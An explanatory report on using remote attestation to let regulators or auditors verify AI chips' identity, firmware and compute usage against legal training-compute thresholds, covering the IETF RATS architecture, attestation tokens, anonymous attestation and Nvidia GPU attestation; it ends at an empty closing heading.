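# Remote attestation for reporting AI chip usage to third-party verifiers

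## What remote attestation is and why AI chip usage needs it

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a device produces signed statements about itself that a distant party can check without trusting the device's owner. Companies already use it in cloud computing, where a customer renting a machine wants proof of what software it runs before sending it confidential data. Researchers in AI governance have asked whether the same procedure could let a regulator, an auditor or the other party to a treaty check an AI chip's report of how much it has computed. AI chips now on sale can prove which chip they are and which firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) they run, but methods for proving what a chip has done are still mostly proposals.

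### Compute thresholds and who supplies the figures

The demand comes largely from regulation. Regulators want to identify the most capable AI models early, and they do this using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. The provider must also evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

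The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still in the law as of 27 July 2026, according to *Article 51* on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, though the Commission can change it when technology requires. Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that on 2 August the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

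The United States had a comparable rule until January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order, issued in October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about any system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Britain relies on voluntary agreements with developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares the three approaches and finds the same weakness in each: the compute figures come from the developers, and no government has an independent technical means of checking them.

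How much room this leaves is easiest to see in the EU's own counting rules. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers, lets them estimate training compute by any method, so long as the result is accurate to within 30% in their "best judgement". One accepted method starts from the hardware and multiplies four numbers:

$$C = N \times T \times P \times U$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $T$ the training time in seconds, $P$ the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second, and $U$ the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak the chips actually reach. Take 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running for 30 days at 40% utilisation. The product is about 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Write 35% instead of 40% and it drops to 0.91 × 10^25, and the presumption no longer applies. An outsider has no direct way to tell which utilisation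 figure is right. (The permitted error matters here too: a provider that reports 0.8 × 10^25 in good faith may really have used 1.04 × 10^25.)

Erben and colleagues worry that a provider could report too little compute for a declared model or not declare the model at all. To catch under-reporting, a regulator can ask for a second estimate, based on the model's size and the amount of training data, and compare it with the hardware figure. A tenfold gap would be evidence of non-compliance. But honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, which would be enough to explain the whole dispute in the example above. The inputs to both estimates also come from the provider, so a provider that falsifies them consistently will pass the check.

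The regulator could instead ask the cloud company that rented out the chips, since it already keeps usage records for billing. This is an improvement when the cloud company is independent of the developer, but sometimes they are the same firm. A determined developer can also split a training run among several clouds. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which makes many of the records hard to obtain under EU law. Erben and colleagues conclude that for direct verification, the authority or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware. Remote attestation can provide some of that access without an inspector in every data centre.

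### How a chip answers a challenge

Suppose a regulator uses a server, called the verifier, to check which firmware is running on a particular AI chip abroad. The verifier can reach the chip only through equipment belonging to the chip operator, the company or state that runs the chip and may have reason to misreport. The operator could therefore have written every message the verifier receives.

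Two standard cryptographic tools solve this problem. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string, and even the smallest change to the file produces a completely different string. For example, the widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits beginning with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 digits beginning with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, so matching hashes are very good evidence that two files are identical.

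The other piece is the digital signature. It uses two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The holder of the private key uses it to compute a third number, the signature, from a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact message. The check fails if someone alters the message on the way, and forging a signature without the private key is computationally infeasible.

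The chip in the example keeps its private key in a small security module. Ideally the chip generated the key itself. It is less secure for a manufacturer to generate the key elsewhere, copy it in and then delete the original, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

When the chip powers up, the first code to run comes from read-only memory that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. Before this code starts the firmware, it computes the firmware's hash and stores this hash, called a measurement, where later software cannot overwrite it. Many devices also perform secure boot at this point, in which the start-up code checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and refuses to run firmware without a valid one. But secure boot gives a remote party no evidence of which firmware ran, and an old version with a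 known security hole may still have a valid signature. A verifier can use the measurement to identify the exact version.

The read-only code and the private key form the chip's root of trust, the part that the verifier must simply trust because nothing beneath it can vouch for it. The exchange itself is short:

1. The verifier sends a nonce $n$, a fresh random number that it has never used before.
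2. The security module joins the nonce to the firmware hash $h$ and signs both with the private key $sk$, which gives the signature $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk,\, n \,\|\, h)$. The double bar means "followed by".
3. The chip sends back $h$, $\sigma$ and a certificate chain.
4. The verifier checks all of it, and compares $h$ with its list of hashes of approved firmware.

A valid signature shows only that the message came from the holder of some private key, and the operator could have generated that key on a laptop. The certificate chain links the key to a chip the manufacturer made. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain device. The manufacturer signs a certificate for an intermediate key, perhaps one used for a single product line, and uses the intermediate key to sign the chip's certificate. The verifier starts from the manufacturer's public key,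 which it obtained beforehand, and checks each signature in turn until it reaches the chip's public key.

The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old answer. Without it, the operator could record an accurate answer in January, change the firmware in February and play back the recording for the rest of the year. An old recording fails the check because the signature must cover a new number that the verifier sends with each request. The operator can still block the exchange, but the verifier should then treat the missing answer as a failure.

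A firmware hash stays the same while the chip runs, but a program has to collect any quantities that change, and the operator normally controls every program on its own machines. That program can instead run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine so that even an administrator should be unable to read or alter what runs inside. A verifier can request a measurement of the program, as it does for firmware, and then place more trust in the numbers the program produces. How much more is debatable, because O'Gara and colleagues point out that the physical security of current TEEs was not designed for an untrusted operator with unsupervised access to the chip.

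### State, location and usage

The firmware example covers the chip's state, meaning which chip it is and what firmware and settings it runs. A verifier may also want to know where the chip is or what it has been doing. The same signature scheme works for all of these claims, but the evidence behind the signature is very different for each.

A verifier can check a chip's location by timing its replies. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the challenge, the two signals have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip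 seem farther away, but can make it seem closer only by extracting the private key and putting a copy on a machine nearer the server.

Verifiers need information about chip usage to check compute thresholds. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three aspects of usage: the amount of computation, the type of work (such as AI training or weather simulation), and finer details, such as whether the training data included material on weapons. Even a threshold in FLOP can depend on more than the amount, because the EU's definition treats some kinds of computation differently from others. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples the developer later discards, but lets providers leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and certain calculations repeated to save memory. A counter that tallied every operation on a chip would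 include all of these, so even a perfectly accurate count would give only an upper limit on the chip's contribution to the legal total. The verifier would need to know something about the workload to make a closer estimate.

Readings are also easy to falsify before anything signs them. Suppose the chip has an operation counter, and the security module signs its reading $c$ together with the nonce and the firmware hash:

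$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk,\, n \,\|\, h \,\|\, c)$$

The verifier can establish that this module signed this value of $c$, but the calculation does not test whether $c$ is true. Suppose the chip performs about 10^21 operations over the 30-day training run above, and the operator resets the counter to zero at the end of day 27. When the verifier asks for a report on day 30, it receives a reading of about 10^20, a tenth of what it should be, even though the chip is genuine, the firmware is on the approved list, the nonce is fresh, and the signature is valid.

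Such a reset doesn't require a sophisticated attack. AI chips have counters for operations and memory traffic, but chipmakers added them to help programmers debug and tune software, and O'Gara and colleagues note that users can control and reset them. Ansari rates adapting these counters as the cheapest approach to metering and the weakest against an adversary. The firmware hash avoids this problem because the root of trust computes it before any of the operator's software starts. Usage accumulates over weeks while that software is running, so the counter and its path to the security module need protection the whole time. This is probably the main technical reason why existing products attest a chip's state but not its usage.

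Chips that never report are another problem. A signed reading covers only one chip, and a training run may use tens of thousands. If an operator with 10,000 chips lets 8,000 report accurately and hides the other 2,000, the verifier's total will be wrong even though every signature it receives is genuine and every reading is correct.

### From trusted computing to AI governance

Remote attestation technology predates the debate about AI. In the early 2000s an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, standardised the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip for personal computers that stores hashes of the software loaded at start-up and signs them on request. Processor makers later added trusted execution environments (TEEs), and cloud companies built services on them that let customers process data without exposing it to the provider.

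In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) included these tools in a wider argument that AI developers should make claims that outsiders can verify. They observed that TEEs existed on general-purpose processors but not on chips specialised for machine learning, and they urged industry and academia to develop security features for those chips. Their main concerns were privacy and theft, and they hoped the features could guarantee, for example, that a model would never leave a particular chip. They separately recommended that at least one AI laboratory account in detail for the computing power used in a single project, because no standard for such accounting existed. They suggested that an auditor with good figures might notice that an organisation had more computing power than it had reported using.

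Later work combined the two lines of research. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save snapshots of a model during training, so that an inspector could later check how the model was trained. In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested measuring training through remote attestation from a secure module on the chip. That same year, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, proposed that manufacturers build chips into fixed groups with fast connections within each group and only slow ones outside it, which would limit how many chips could train a model together.

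These proposals use an old technique against a more capable attacker. On a personal computer, attestation mostly guards against malicious software, and in the cloud it guards a customer against a provider with a reputation to lose. A verifier of AI chip usage must guard against an operator who owns the chip, can take it apart in private and may have a government's budget. In a report that grew out of an August 2024 workshop, O'Gara and colleagues therefore want researchers to test the existing components again before anyone relies on them for governance, because the designers had other attackers in mind and a successful attack would now be worth far more.

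## The IETF architecture for remote attestation

In January 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues as RFC 9334 ("request for comments", the IETF's name for its publications). *RATS Architecture*, written for the IETF's working group on remote attestation, describes who takes part in an attestation, which messages they exchange and what they have to trust about one another. It is informational guidance, not an internet standard, and contains no protocol that a chipmaker could implement directly. It does not specify what kind of device is reporting or what it reports, so the same terms apply to an office laptop and an AI chip.

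### Roles and messages

The simplest exchange, in which a regulator's server checks a distant chip's firmware, has only two parties. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish seven roles:

| Role | What it produces | Who could fill it for an AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence: a set of claims about the device | The chip, or the server that contains it |
| Verifier | Attestation result: a signed finding on the evidence | An auditor |
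| Relying party | A decision based on the result | A regulator |
| Endorser | Endorsement: a signed statement that the device can measure and sign reliably | The chipmaker |
| Reference value provider | Reference values, such as hashes of approved firmware | The chipmaker |
| Verifier owner | Rules for judging evidence | The auditor's administrators, or a treaty body that instructs them |
| Relying party owner | Rules for acting on the result | The officials who set the regulator's policy |

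The manufacturer's certificate for a chip's key is an endorsement, and a list of approved firmware hashes is a set of reference values. The auditor judges the evidence, and the regulator then judges the auditor's finding, each by its own rules. The auditor's rules can require a claim to equal a reference value, fall within a range, belong to an approved set or agree with another claim. A range check can reject impossibly high usage claims, because a chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second can perform at most 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 30 days. But an operator who wants to stay under a threshold will report too little, and a lower limit can't catch this because the chip may really have been idle.

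The auditor signs its finding and sends it to the regulator. The finding can be a plain yes or no, or it can include the readings. The regulator might add up the readings from all of an operator's chips and open an inquiry if the total exceeds 10^25. The regulator needs to trust only the auditor's key, while the auditor handles each chipmaker's keys and formats.

One organisation can hold several roles. A chipmaker is the natural endorser and reference value provider. If it also ran the verifier, the regulator would depend on one company for the chip's keys, the list of approved firmware and the verifier's finding. A regulator, or each side of a treaty, could run its own verifier instead, but would still need the maker's endorsements and firmware hashes. It would also have to choose a format for its rules, because the working group's charter (published with the IETF's *Remote ATtestation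 ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*) puts such formats out of scope. In April 2026 the group's documents on endorsements and on a format for attestation results were still drafts.

### Inside the attester

Birkholz and colleagues divide the attester into a target environment, which the claims describe, and an attesting environment, which collects and signs the claims. When a chip reports its firmware hash, the firmware is the target environment, and the read-only start-up code and the security module make up the attesting environment.

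The attesting environment includes the components that collect claims as well as the one that signs them. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of the Trusted Platform Module, the security chip in personal computers. It takes no measurements itself, so another component must supply them, and the two together form the attesting environment. By the same reasoning, the attesting environment of an AI chip that reports an operation count consists of the security module, the counter and the path between them. The architecture assumes enough isolation that the target environment cannot tamper with the attesting environment. This assumption fails if the operator's software can reset the counter, however well the chip protects its signing key.

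Most devices start up in stages, and each stage can vouch for the next. On an AI chip with a metering program, layered attestation might go like this:

1. The start-up code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the small program that loads everything else. It signs this hash, or stores it where the bootloader cannot change it.
2. The bootloader hashes the main firmware, signs the hash and starts the firmware.
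3. The firmware hashes the metering program, signs the hash and starts the program.

The verifier receives three sets of claims and compares each with its reference values. It relies on the chipmaker's endorsement for the read-only start-up code, because that code is part of the root of trust. If the operator installs a modified bootloader that always reports the approved firmware hash, the start-up code records the modified bootloader's own hash, and the verifier will notice. But each layer measures the next before it starts, so if an operator breaks into the metering program a week later, the program's recorded hash doesn't change. This matters little for a firmware report, but a usage report depends on what the program does for the rest of the month.

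AI chips usually work in groups, which the architecture can model as composite devices. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large network router with many slots, where each slot produces its own evidence but only a main slot can communicate with the verifier. Similarly, in a server with eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common type of AI chip), each GPU is an attester with its own key. The server's main processor, or a separate security controller, acts as the lead attester. It passes the verifier's nonce to the GPUs, collects eight signed replies, adds its own evidence about the server's layout and sends everything to the verifier.

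The evidence about the layout could help with counting. A GPU can report only on itself, so seven GPUs that answer correctly give no hint of an eighth. If the lead attester reports eight GPUs and the verifier receives seven replies, the gap is obvious. This works only if the operator cannot make the lead attester leave one out, so the lead attester needs an isolated attesting environment and an endorsement of its own. (A whole server that never reports stays invisible either way.)

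The lead attester can also check the GPUs' evidence itself and pass on only the results. For 10,000 GPUs, the auditor would check 1,250 servers instead of 10,000 chips, but it would have to trust 1,250 small verifiers inside the operator's buildings.

### Passport and background check

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for the auditor's finding to reach the regulator. In the passport model, the chip sends its evidence to the auditor, which returns a signed result. The operator's equipment keeps the result and shows it to the regulator on request, so the regulator never receives the raw evidence, much as a traveller proves their identity to the passport office and afterwards shows only the passport.

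In the background-check model, the chip sends its evidence to the regulator, which forwards it to the auditor without interpreting it and gets the result back. An employer does something similar when it contacts an applicant's previous employers. Birkholz and colleagues note that this may make the evidence visible to the relying party, here the regulator. An operator that objects could encrypt the evidence so that only the auditor can read it.

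When the verifier is unreachable, a chip under the passport model cannot obtain a new result, but the operator can keep presenting the old one until it expires. The background-check model needs the verifier for every check, so the regulator gets no result until the connection returns.

The passport model's tolerance of outages is convenient for checking firmware, which rarely changes, but it is a weakness for reporting usage. If a result stays valid for 30 days, the operator can present it when it is 29 days old, and by then the chip may have done almost a month of unreported work. The operator also holds the results, so it can withhold one that looks bad. In a background check, the regulator knows when it asked and can see that no answer came. The background-check model therefore seems better suited to usage reports, although an auditor could achieve much the same under the passport model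 by sending the regulator a copy of every result. A chip could also use both models, carrying a passport for cloud customers while answering a regulator's background checks.

### What each party has to trust

A valid signature is useful only if several assumptions hold. Most of the assumptions below come from the trust model of Birkholz and colleagues, and the one about the signing key comes from their security requirements. The consequences apply when an auditor collects usage reports for a regulator.

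1. The regulator trusts the auditor's verifier. It stores the verifier's public key and assumes that nobody has compromised the verifier since. If somebody has, the regulator may receive a correctly signed total that has nothing to do with the chips' evidence. The regulator can lower this risk by making the verifier attest its own software first.
2. The regulator trusts the people who set the rules in its own systems. If one of them changes the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, an accurate report of 5 × 10^25 will pass.
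3. The verifier trusts the chipmaker's endorsements. If the maker endorses a key that the operator controls, by mistake or under pressure, the operator can invent chips and write whatever readings it likes for them.
4. The verifier trusts the lower layers of the chip to report correctly on the layers above. If the operator has compromised the firmware, the metering program's hash is worthless, and so are its readings.
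5. The signing key stays inside the attesting environment. An operator who extracts it can sign low readings on an ordinary computer while the real chip runs unreported.
6. The operator trusts the verifier with sensitive evidence, and under the background-check model it may have to trust the regulator too. If it does not, it has a reason to withhold the evidence, and then there is no usage report at all.
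7. The chipmaker and the verifier's owner trust the verifier enough to supply it with endorsements, reference values and rules. Without current firmware hashes, the verifier has to reject honest chips after an update or accept firmware it cannot identify.

Assumptions 4 and 5 are the hardest to maintain for AI chips because the party being verified has the hardware. Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier might trust a device on its own premises but distrust an identical device held by someone else. They suggest limiting trust to particular devices, either by having the owner run its own endorser, which vouches only for devices it owns, or by having the verifier store the keys of individual devices.

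This advice suits a company checking its own laptops, but with AI chips the auditor is checking the owner, and an operator that ran its own endorser would be vouching for itself. Storing individual keys is more promising. A regulator could keep a register of the chips in each data centre and accept reports only from those, so an operator couldn't substitute a spare chip from elsewhere. The register would not stop an operator from opening a registered chip and extracting its key.

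Birkholz and colleagues consider cases where device owners, such as mobile phone users, must not have access to the keys in their own devices. For highly protected systems, they mention hardware that resists attackers who strip a chip's packaging, disturb its power supply or clock, or infer secrets from its power use and radio emissions. But they describe levels of protection from low to high without requiring any particular one, so a regulator would have to require resistance to physical tampering in its own rules.

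### Showing that a report is recent

Birkholz and colleagues describe three common ways for a verifier to find out how old a report is.

The chip can sign a timestamp together with its claims, and the verifier compares the timestamp with its own clock. The timestamp must come from a clock that the operator cannot set, but in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area.

A nonce removes the need for a clock on the chip. The verifier knows when it sent the random number, and the chip must have signed the report after that. But the verifier has to start every exchange and keep a record of each nonce until the matching report arrives.

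The remaining option is an epoch identifier, a value that a separate server broadcasts at intervals, perhaps once an hour. Each chip includes the latest identifier in its evidence. A verifier checking 10,000 chips would need to remember only the last few identifiers instead of 10,000 nonces. It keeps more than one because messages take time to arrive. If an attacker delays the identifiers on their way to the verifier, old evidence can look current. But an operator normally controls only its own chips' connection, and delaying identifiers there would make its reports look older. The IETF's format for these identifiers was also still a draft in April 2026.

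A nonce has a limitation that matters a great deal for usage. It dates the signature, and the chip may have taken the reading long before it signed. Birkholz and colleagues deal with this by having the chip also report the delay between the two. Let $v_1$ be the time when the verifier sends the nonce and $v_2$ the time when it checks the reply, both on the verifier's clock. Let $a_1$ be the time when the chip reads its counter and $a_2$ the time when it signs, both on the chip's clock. The verifier accepts the reading only if

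$$(v_2 - v_1) + (a_2 - a_1) < L$$

where $L$ is the greatest age it allows. The chip cannot have signed before $v_1$, so at most $v_2 - v_1$ has passed since the signature. Adding the delay before the signature gives the greatest possible age of the reading. Each subtraction uses a single clock, so the two clocks don't have to agree.

Suppose the auditor sets $L$ to 600 seconds. It sends a nonce and checks the reply five seconds later. The signature is valid, the nonce is correct and the firmware is on the approved list. But the metering program saved its counter reading three days ago, so the signed message includes a delay of 259,200 seconds. Adding the five seconds gives 259,205, which exceeds $L$, and the auditor rejects the report. At 40% utilisation, the reading omits about 10^20 operations from those three days, a tenth of the chip's monthly total. On the auditor's second attempt,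 the chip takes a new reading two seconds before it signs. If the reply again takes five seconds, the sum is seven seconds and the reading passes.

The chip reports the delay as one of its claims. An operator who controls the metering program could report two seconds instead of 259,200, so the chip would have to protect its timer as carefully as its counter.

### Usage claims and the Entity Attestation Token

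Usage claims fit into this architecture as it is. Birkholz and colleagues define evidence broadly enough to include telemetry, the readings that a device collects about its own operation, but they don't define an operation counter or a format for sending its readings.

In April 2025 the IETF followed with a general format, RFC 9711, this time on its standards track. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a signed message made up of named claims, written either as text or in a compact binary form. The standard claims include a device's permanent identifier, manufacturer and software, but none covers the number of operations performed, utilisation, energy use or type of workload. The closest are uptime, boot count and location.

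Uptime is the number of seconds since the device last started, and boot count is the number of times it has ever started. They are most informative together. Suppose a chip reports a boot count of 17 and an uptime of 86,400 seconds, and 30 days later a boot count of 17 and an uptime of 2,678,400. Uptime rose by exactly 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), so the chip has been on the whole time. The upper limit on its operations is therefore the same 2.6 × 10^21 as in the range check, although a chip that sat idle all month would report the same figures.

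If the second report instead gives a boot count of 19 and an uptime of 3,600 seconds, the chip has restarted twice, most recently an hour before the report. The auditor cannot tell when the other restart happened or how long the chip was off. Another claim, the boot seed, is a new value the device creates at each start. It shows whether two reports come from the same session, but not how many sessions came between them. None of these claims would reveal that the operator had reset an operation counter in software on day 27, because the chip keeps running and its uptime and boot count continue as normal.

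The location claim gives latitude and longitude, and optionally speed, heading and accuracy. If the device has had no recent satellite contact, the position may be hours old, and the device can add a timestamp or the position's age. A regulator might use location to decide whose law applies to a chip, but the claim does not show whether the chip was working. The device determines its own position, whereas in a scheme based on reply times the verifier takes the measurement.

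Debug status may be more useful for metering than any of these. Debug facilities let someone inspect or change programs while they run, so an operator with access to them might edit the metering program's total. Lundblade and colleagues define five levels, from "enabled" to "disabled fully and permanently". "Disabled" covers only the present moment, and the operator may have had the facilities on an hour earlier. "Disabled since boot" covers the whole session, so together with an unchanged boot count it would rule out this kind of editing for the month, if the claims are accurate. In a server of eight GPUs, each GPU has to report its own debug status, because a claim about the server does not carry over to its parts.

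The format can combine the evidence from such a server. Each GPU signs its own token, and the lead attester places all eight inside a larger token that it signs itself. This outer signature ties the eight tokens to one server. If the operator could send the nine tokens separately, it could replace the token of a GPU it had tampered with with a good one from another machine. A GPU without its own key can still appear as a plain list of claims in the larger token, but then only the lead attester's signature authenticates its readings.

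A chipmaker that wants to report a count of operations can define its own claim or register one for general use. By default, a receiver ignores any claim it does not recognise, so an auditor whose software predates the new claim would accept the token and overlook the count. To prevent this, the parties can agree on a profile, a document that specifies which claims and cryptographic methods an application uses.

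A profile cannot guarantee that a reading is true, however. Lundblade and colleagues define the meaning of each claim but deliberately set no minimum level of security for it. Their example is the permanent identifier, which must never change, although the specification requires no defence against an attacker who changes it. An operation count could likewise have a precise definition and a standard name but come from a counter that any user can reset. The auditor has to learn from the chipmaker, or from a certification, how the chip protects the counter.

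### Privacy and the problem of anonymous chips

Evidence reveals a lot about the device's operator. An attacker can use the firmware version to choose which known security holes to try. A permanent identifier lets anyone who receives it recognise the device again, and a boot seed does the same until the next restart. Usage claims would add commercial information, since frequent readings from a whole cluster would show when a company's training runs start and finish and roughly how large they are.

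For these reasons, a chip may require the verifier to prove its identity before the chip sends anything. The chip can also ask the verifier to attest its own software, which temporarily reverses their roles. One side has to go first, and its evidence must be safe to show to a party whose software it has not yet checked. An auditor that publishes its verification software would be a natural choice to go first, since its evidence would contain few secrets.

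The auditor can also limit what it passes on. It might receive hourly readings but give the regulator only a monthly total, or only a statement that the total is below the threshold. Lundblade and colleagues point out that each relying party then has to understand how the verifier processes claims. For example, a regulator told only that the total is below the threshold needs to know which chips the auditor counted and how it handled missing reports.

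A more radical approach hides which device signed. Birkholz, Newton and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture*, fit an older cryptographic scheme, Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), into the IETF's set of roles. Their text is a working draft, and its March 2026 version was due to expire in September. DAA adds an issuer, which may be the chipmaker or an independent service, and works as follows:

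1. The chip identifies itself to the issuer and shows that it is genuine. The issuer gives it a credential made with a private key that the issuer uses for a whole group of chips.
2. Each time the chip signs evidence, it randomises the credential, so that no two uses look alike.
3. The verifier checks the credential with the group's public key. This establishes that some chip in the group signed the evidence, but not which one.

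If the group is large enough, the issuer and the verifier cannot identify the chip even by working together. This could appeal to an operator that wants to prove its firmware is up to date without revealing how many machines it runs or which ones.

DAA's anonymity is a serious problem for adding up usage. If an operator has 10,000 chips and 2,000 of them do very little work, it can have each of those 2,000 answer five times. The auditor then receives 10,000 valid signatures and a total that is far too low. The auditor also can't subtract last month's reading from this month's, because it doesn't know which readings come from the same chip. A chip can't safely send a running total either, because the draft requires that the evidence not identify the device, and a number more than 20 digits long is almost as distinctive as a serial number.

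Excluding a compromised chip is difficult too. If the verifier obtains the chip's leaked private key, it can recognise and reject that chip's signatures. Otherwise it can keep a list of suspect signatures and require every chip to prove that it made none of them.

Some versions of DAA offer a compromise by letting the verifier recognise that two signatures come from the same chip without learning which chip it is. Lundblade and colleagues suggest another, in which a device hashes its permanent identifier together with the receiver's identity, so that each receiver sees a different but stable identifier. With either method, an auditor could count each chip once and follow its readings from month to month. If the auditor also knew that the operator had bought 10,000 chips, and only 8,000 distinct chips reported, it would know that 2,000 had not reported. To find out which 2,000, it would have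 to identify the chips that did report.

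## How an Nvidia GPU proves its identity and firmware today

Unlike anonymous attestation, attestation by Nvidia's data-centre GPUs identifies the individual chip. Each GPU has its own key, which Nvidia's certificates tie to that chip, and uses it to sign statements about its identity, firmware and configuration. These statements do not include how much the GPU has computed.

### Which hardware can attest

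GPU attestation is part of Nvidia's confidential computing feature, which extends a TEE from a server's main processor to its GPUs. Nvidia launched the feature in 2023 with the Hopper generation, whose best-known chip is the H100. Hopper was the first GPU family to support a TEE, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024).

The GPU depends on the server's main processor for attestation. A cloud customer usually rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor uses a technology such as Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) to encrypt the machine's memory so that the cloud company cannot read it. The virtual machine also runs the GPU's driver, the software that controls the GPU, and attestation requests normally pass through the driver.

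Three documents show how attestation support differs between GPU generations and how it has spread to other parts of a cluster: Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) and Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

| Hardware | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Ampere GPUs | Nvidia's verifier recognises their attestation reports, but they predate the GPU TEE |
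| Hopper GPUs | A TEE, secure boot, and attestation of identity and firmware |
| Blackwell GPUs | The same, plus encryption of traffic between GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's direct high-speed link |
| NVLink 6 switches, ConnectX-7, 8 and 9 network adapters, BlueField-3 network processors | Attestation of identity and firmware |

Nvidia publishes only an outline of how the GPU performs attestation internally. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account, pieced together from patents, talks and experiments that intercepted messages between an H100 and its software. Some details remain uncertain. For example, an Nvidia talk attributes attestation to one of the GPU's small internal processors, while Nvidia's patents attribute it to another. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted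 part of the chip.

### One attestation from start to finish

Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into the silicon of each H100 at the factory. Gu and colleagues found evidence that only a security processor called SEC2 can read this key. The GPU signs its attestation reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives from a hierarchy of identities in the silicon. A chain of certificates connects the attestation key to Nvidia's root key.

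Nvidia describes such a chain in more detail for BlueField-3, where it has six levels. Three certificates come with the device's software image, and Nvidia installs another in write-protected memory during production. The device generates the rest each time it starts, and it signs its reports with the last certificate's private key.

When the H100 starts, one of its internal processors goes through secure boot. The driver on the host machine then sends this processor more firmware, which manages the rest of the GPU, and the processor checks Nvidia's signature on that firmware before launching it. Because part of the GPU's firmware comes from the driver, the auditor will need to check the driver's version as well as the firmware stored on the GPU.

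The attestation itself uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol by which a component proves its identity and reports measurements. The driver acts as the requester and the GPU as the responder. A developer's post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, gives the order of events, which runs roughly like this:

1. The auditor generates a nonce and sends it to the virtual machine, where Nvidia's management software hands it to the driver.
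2. The driver asks the GPU for signed measurements and includes the nonce in its request.
3. The GPU returns its measurements with a signature, and the driver also collects the GPU's certificates.
4. The auditor receives everything and checks the certificates, then the signature, then the measurements.

The signature covers more than the measurements. Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati (2026), in *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment*, list what a third party needs to reconstruct it under SPDM version 1.3.2. Let $V$ be the opening messages, in which the two sides agree on a protocol version and cryptographic algorithms. Let $q_1, \dots, q_k$ be the requests for measurements and $r_1, \dots, r_k$ the replies. The device signs a hash $H$ of the whole conversation, preceded by a standard prefix $p$:

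$$L = V \,\|\, q_1 \,\|\, r_1 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, q_k \,\|\, r_k, \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk,\; p \,\|\, H(L))$$

Each side sends a 32-byte nonce. An operator who controls the connection could try to delete an unfavorable measurement, or change the opening messages so that the two sides agree on a weaker algorithm. Either change alters $L$, so the signature no longer matches.

According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the auditor's verification software confirms that each certificate in the chain is valid and unexpired. It also checks with an online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, perhaps because someone extracted a chip's key. The service uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) and returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This exchange has its own nonce so that an attacker cannot replay a "good" result from before the revocation. The software then checks the report's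 signature and the auditor's nonce, and confirms that a firmware identifier in the GPU's certificate matches the report.

Nvidia publishes reference values for the measurements in signed files called reference integrity manifests, one for each version of the driver and one for each version of the VBIOS, the firmware stored with the GPU. An example on an IETF wiki page is NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05, the manifest for driver version 535.104.05 on the chip inside the H100. The software fetches the two manifests that match the GPU's reported versions, checks their signatures and certificates, and compares each measurement with its reference value.

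An old but genuine VBIOS with a known security hole can pass this comparison. The software looks up the manifest for the version the GPU reports, so the old firmware should match its own manifest unless Nvidia has revoked that manifest's certificate. The auditor would therefore need to set its own minimum version.

Finally, the verifier produces the attestation result, which in Nvidia's format is a token with a single true-or-false verdict and a hash of a more detailed set of claims for the GPU.

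### What Nvidia's claims cover

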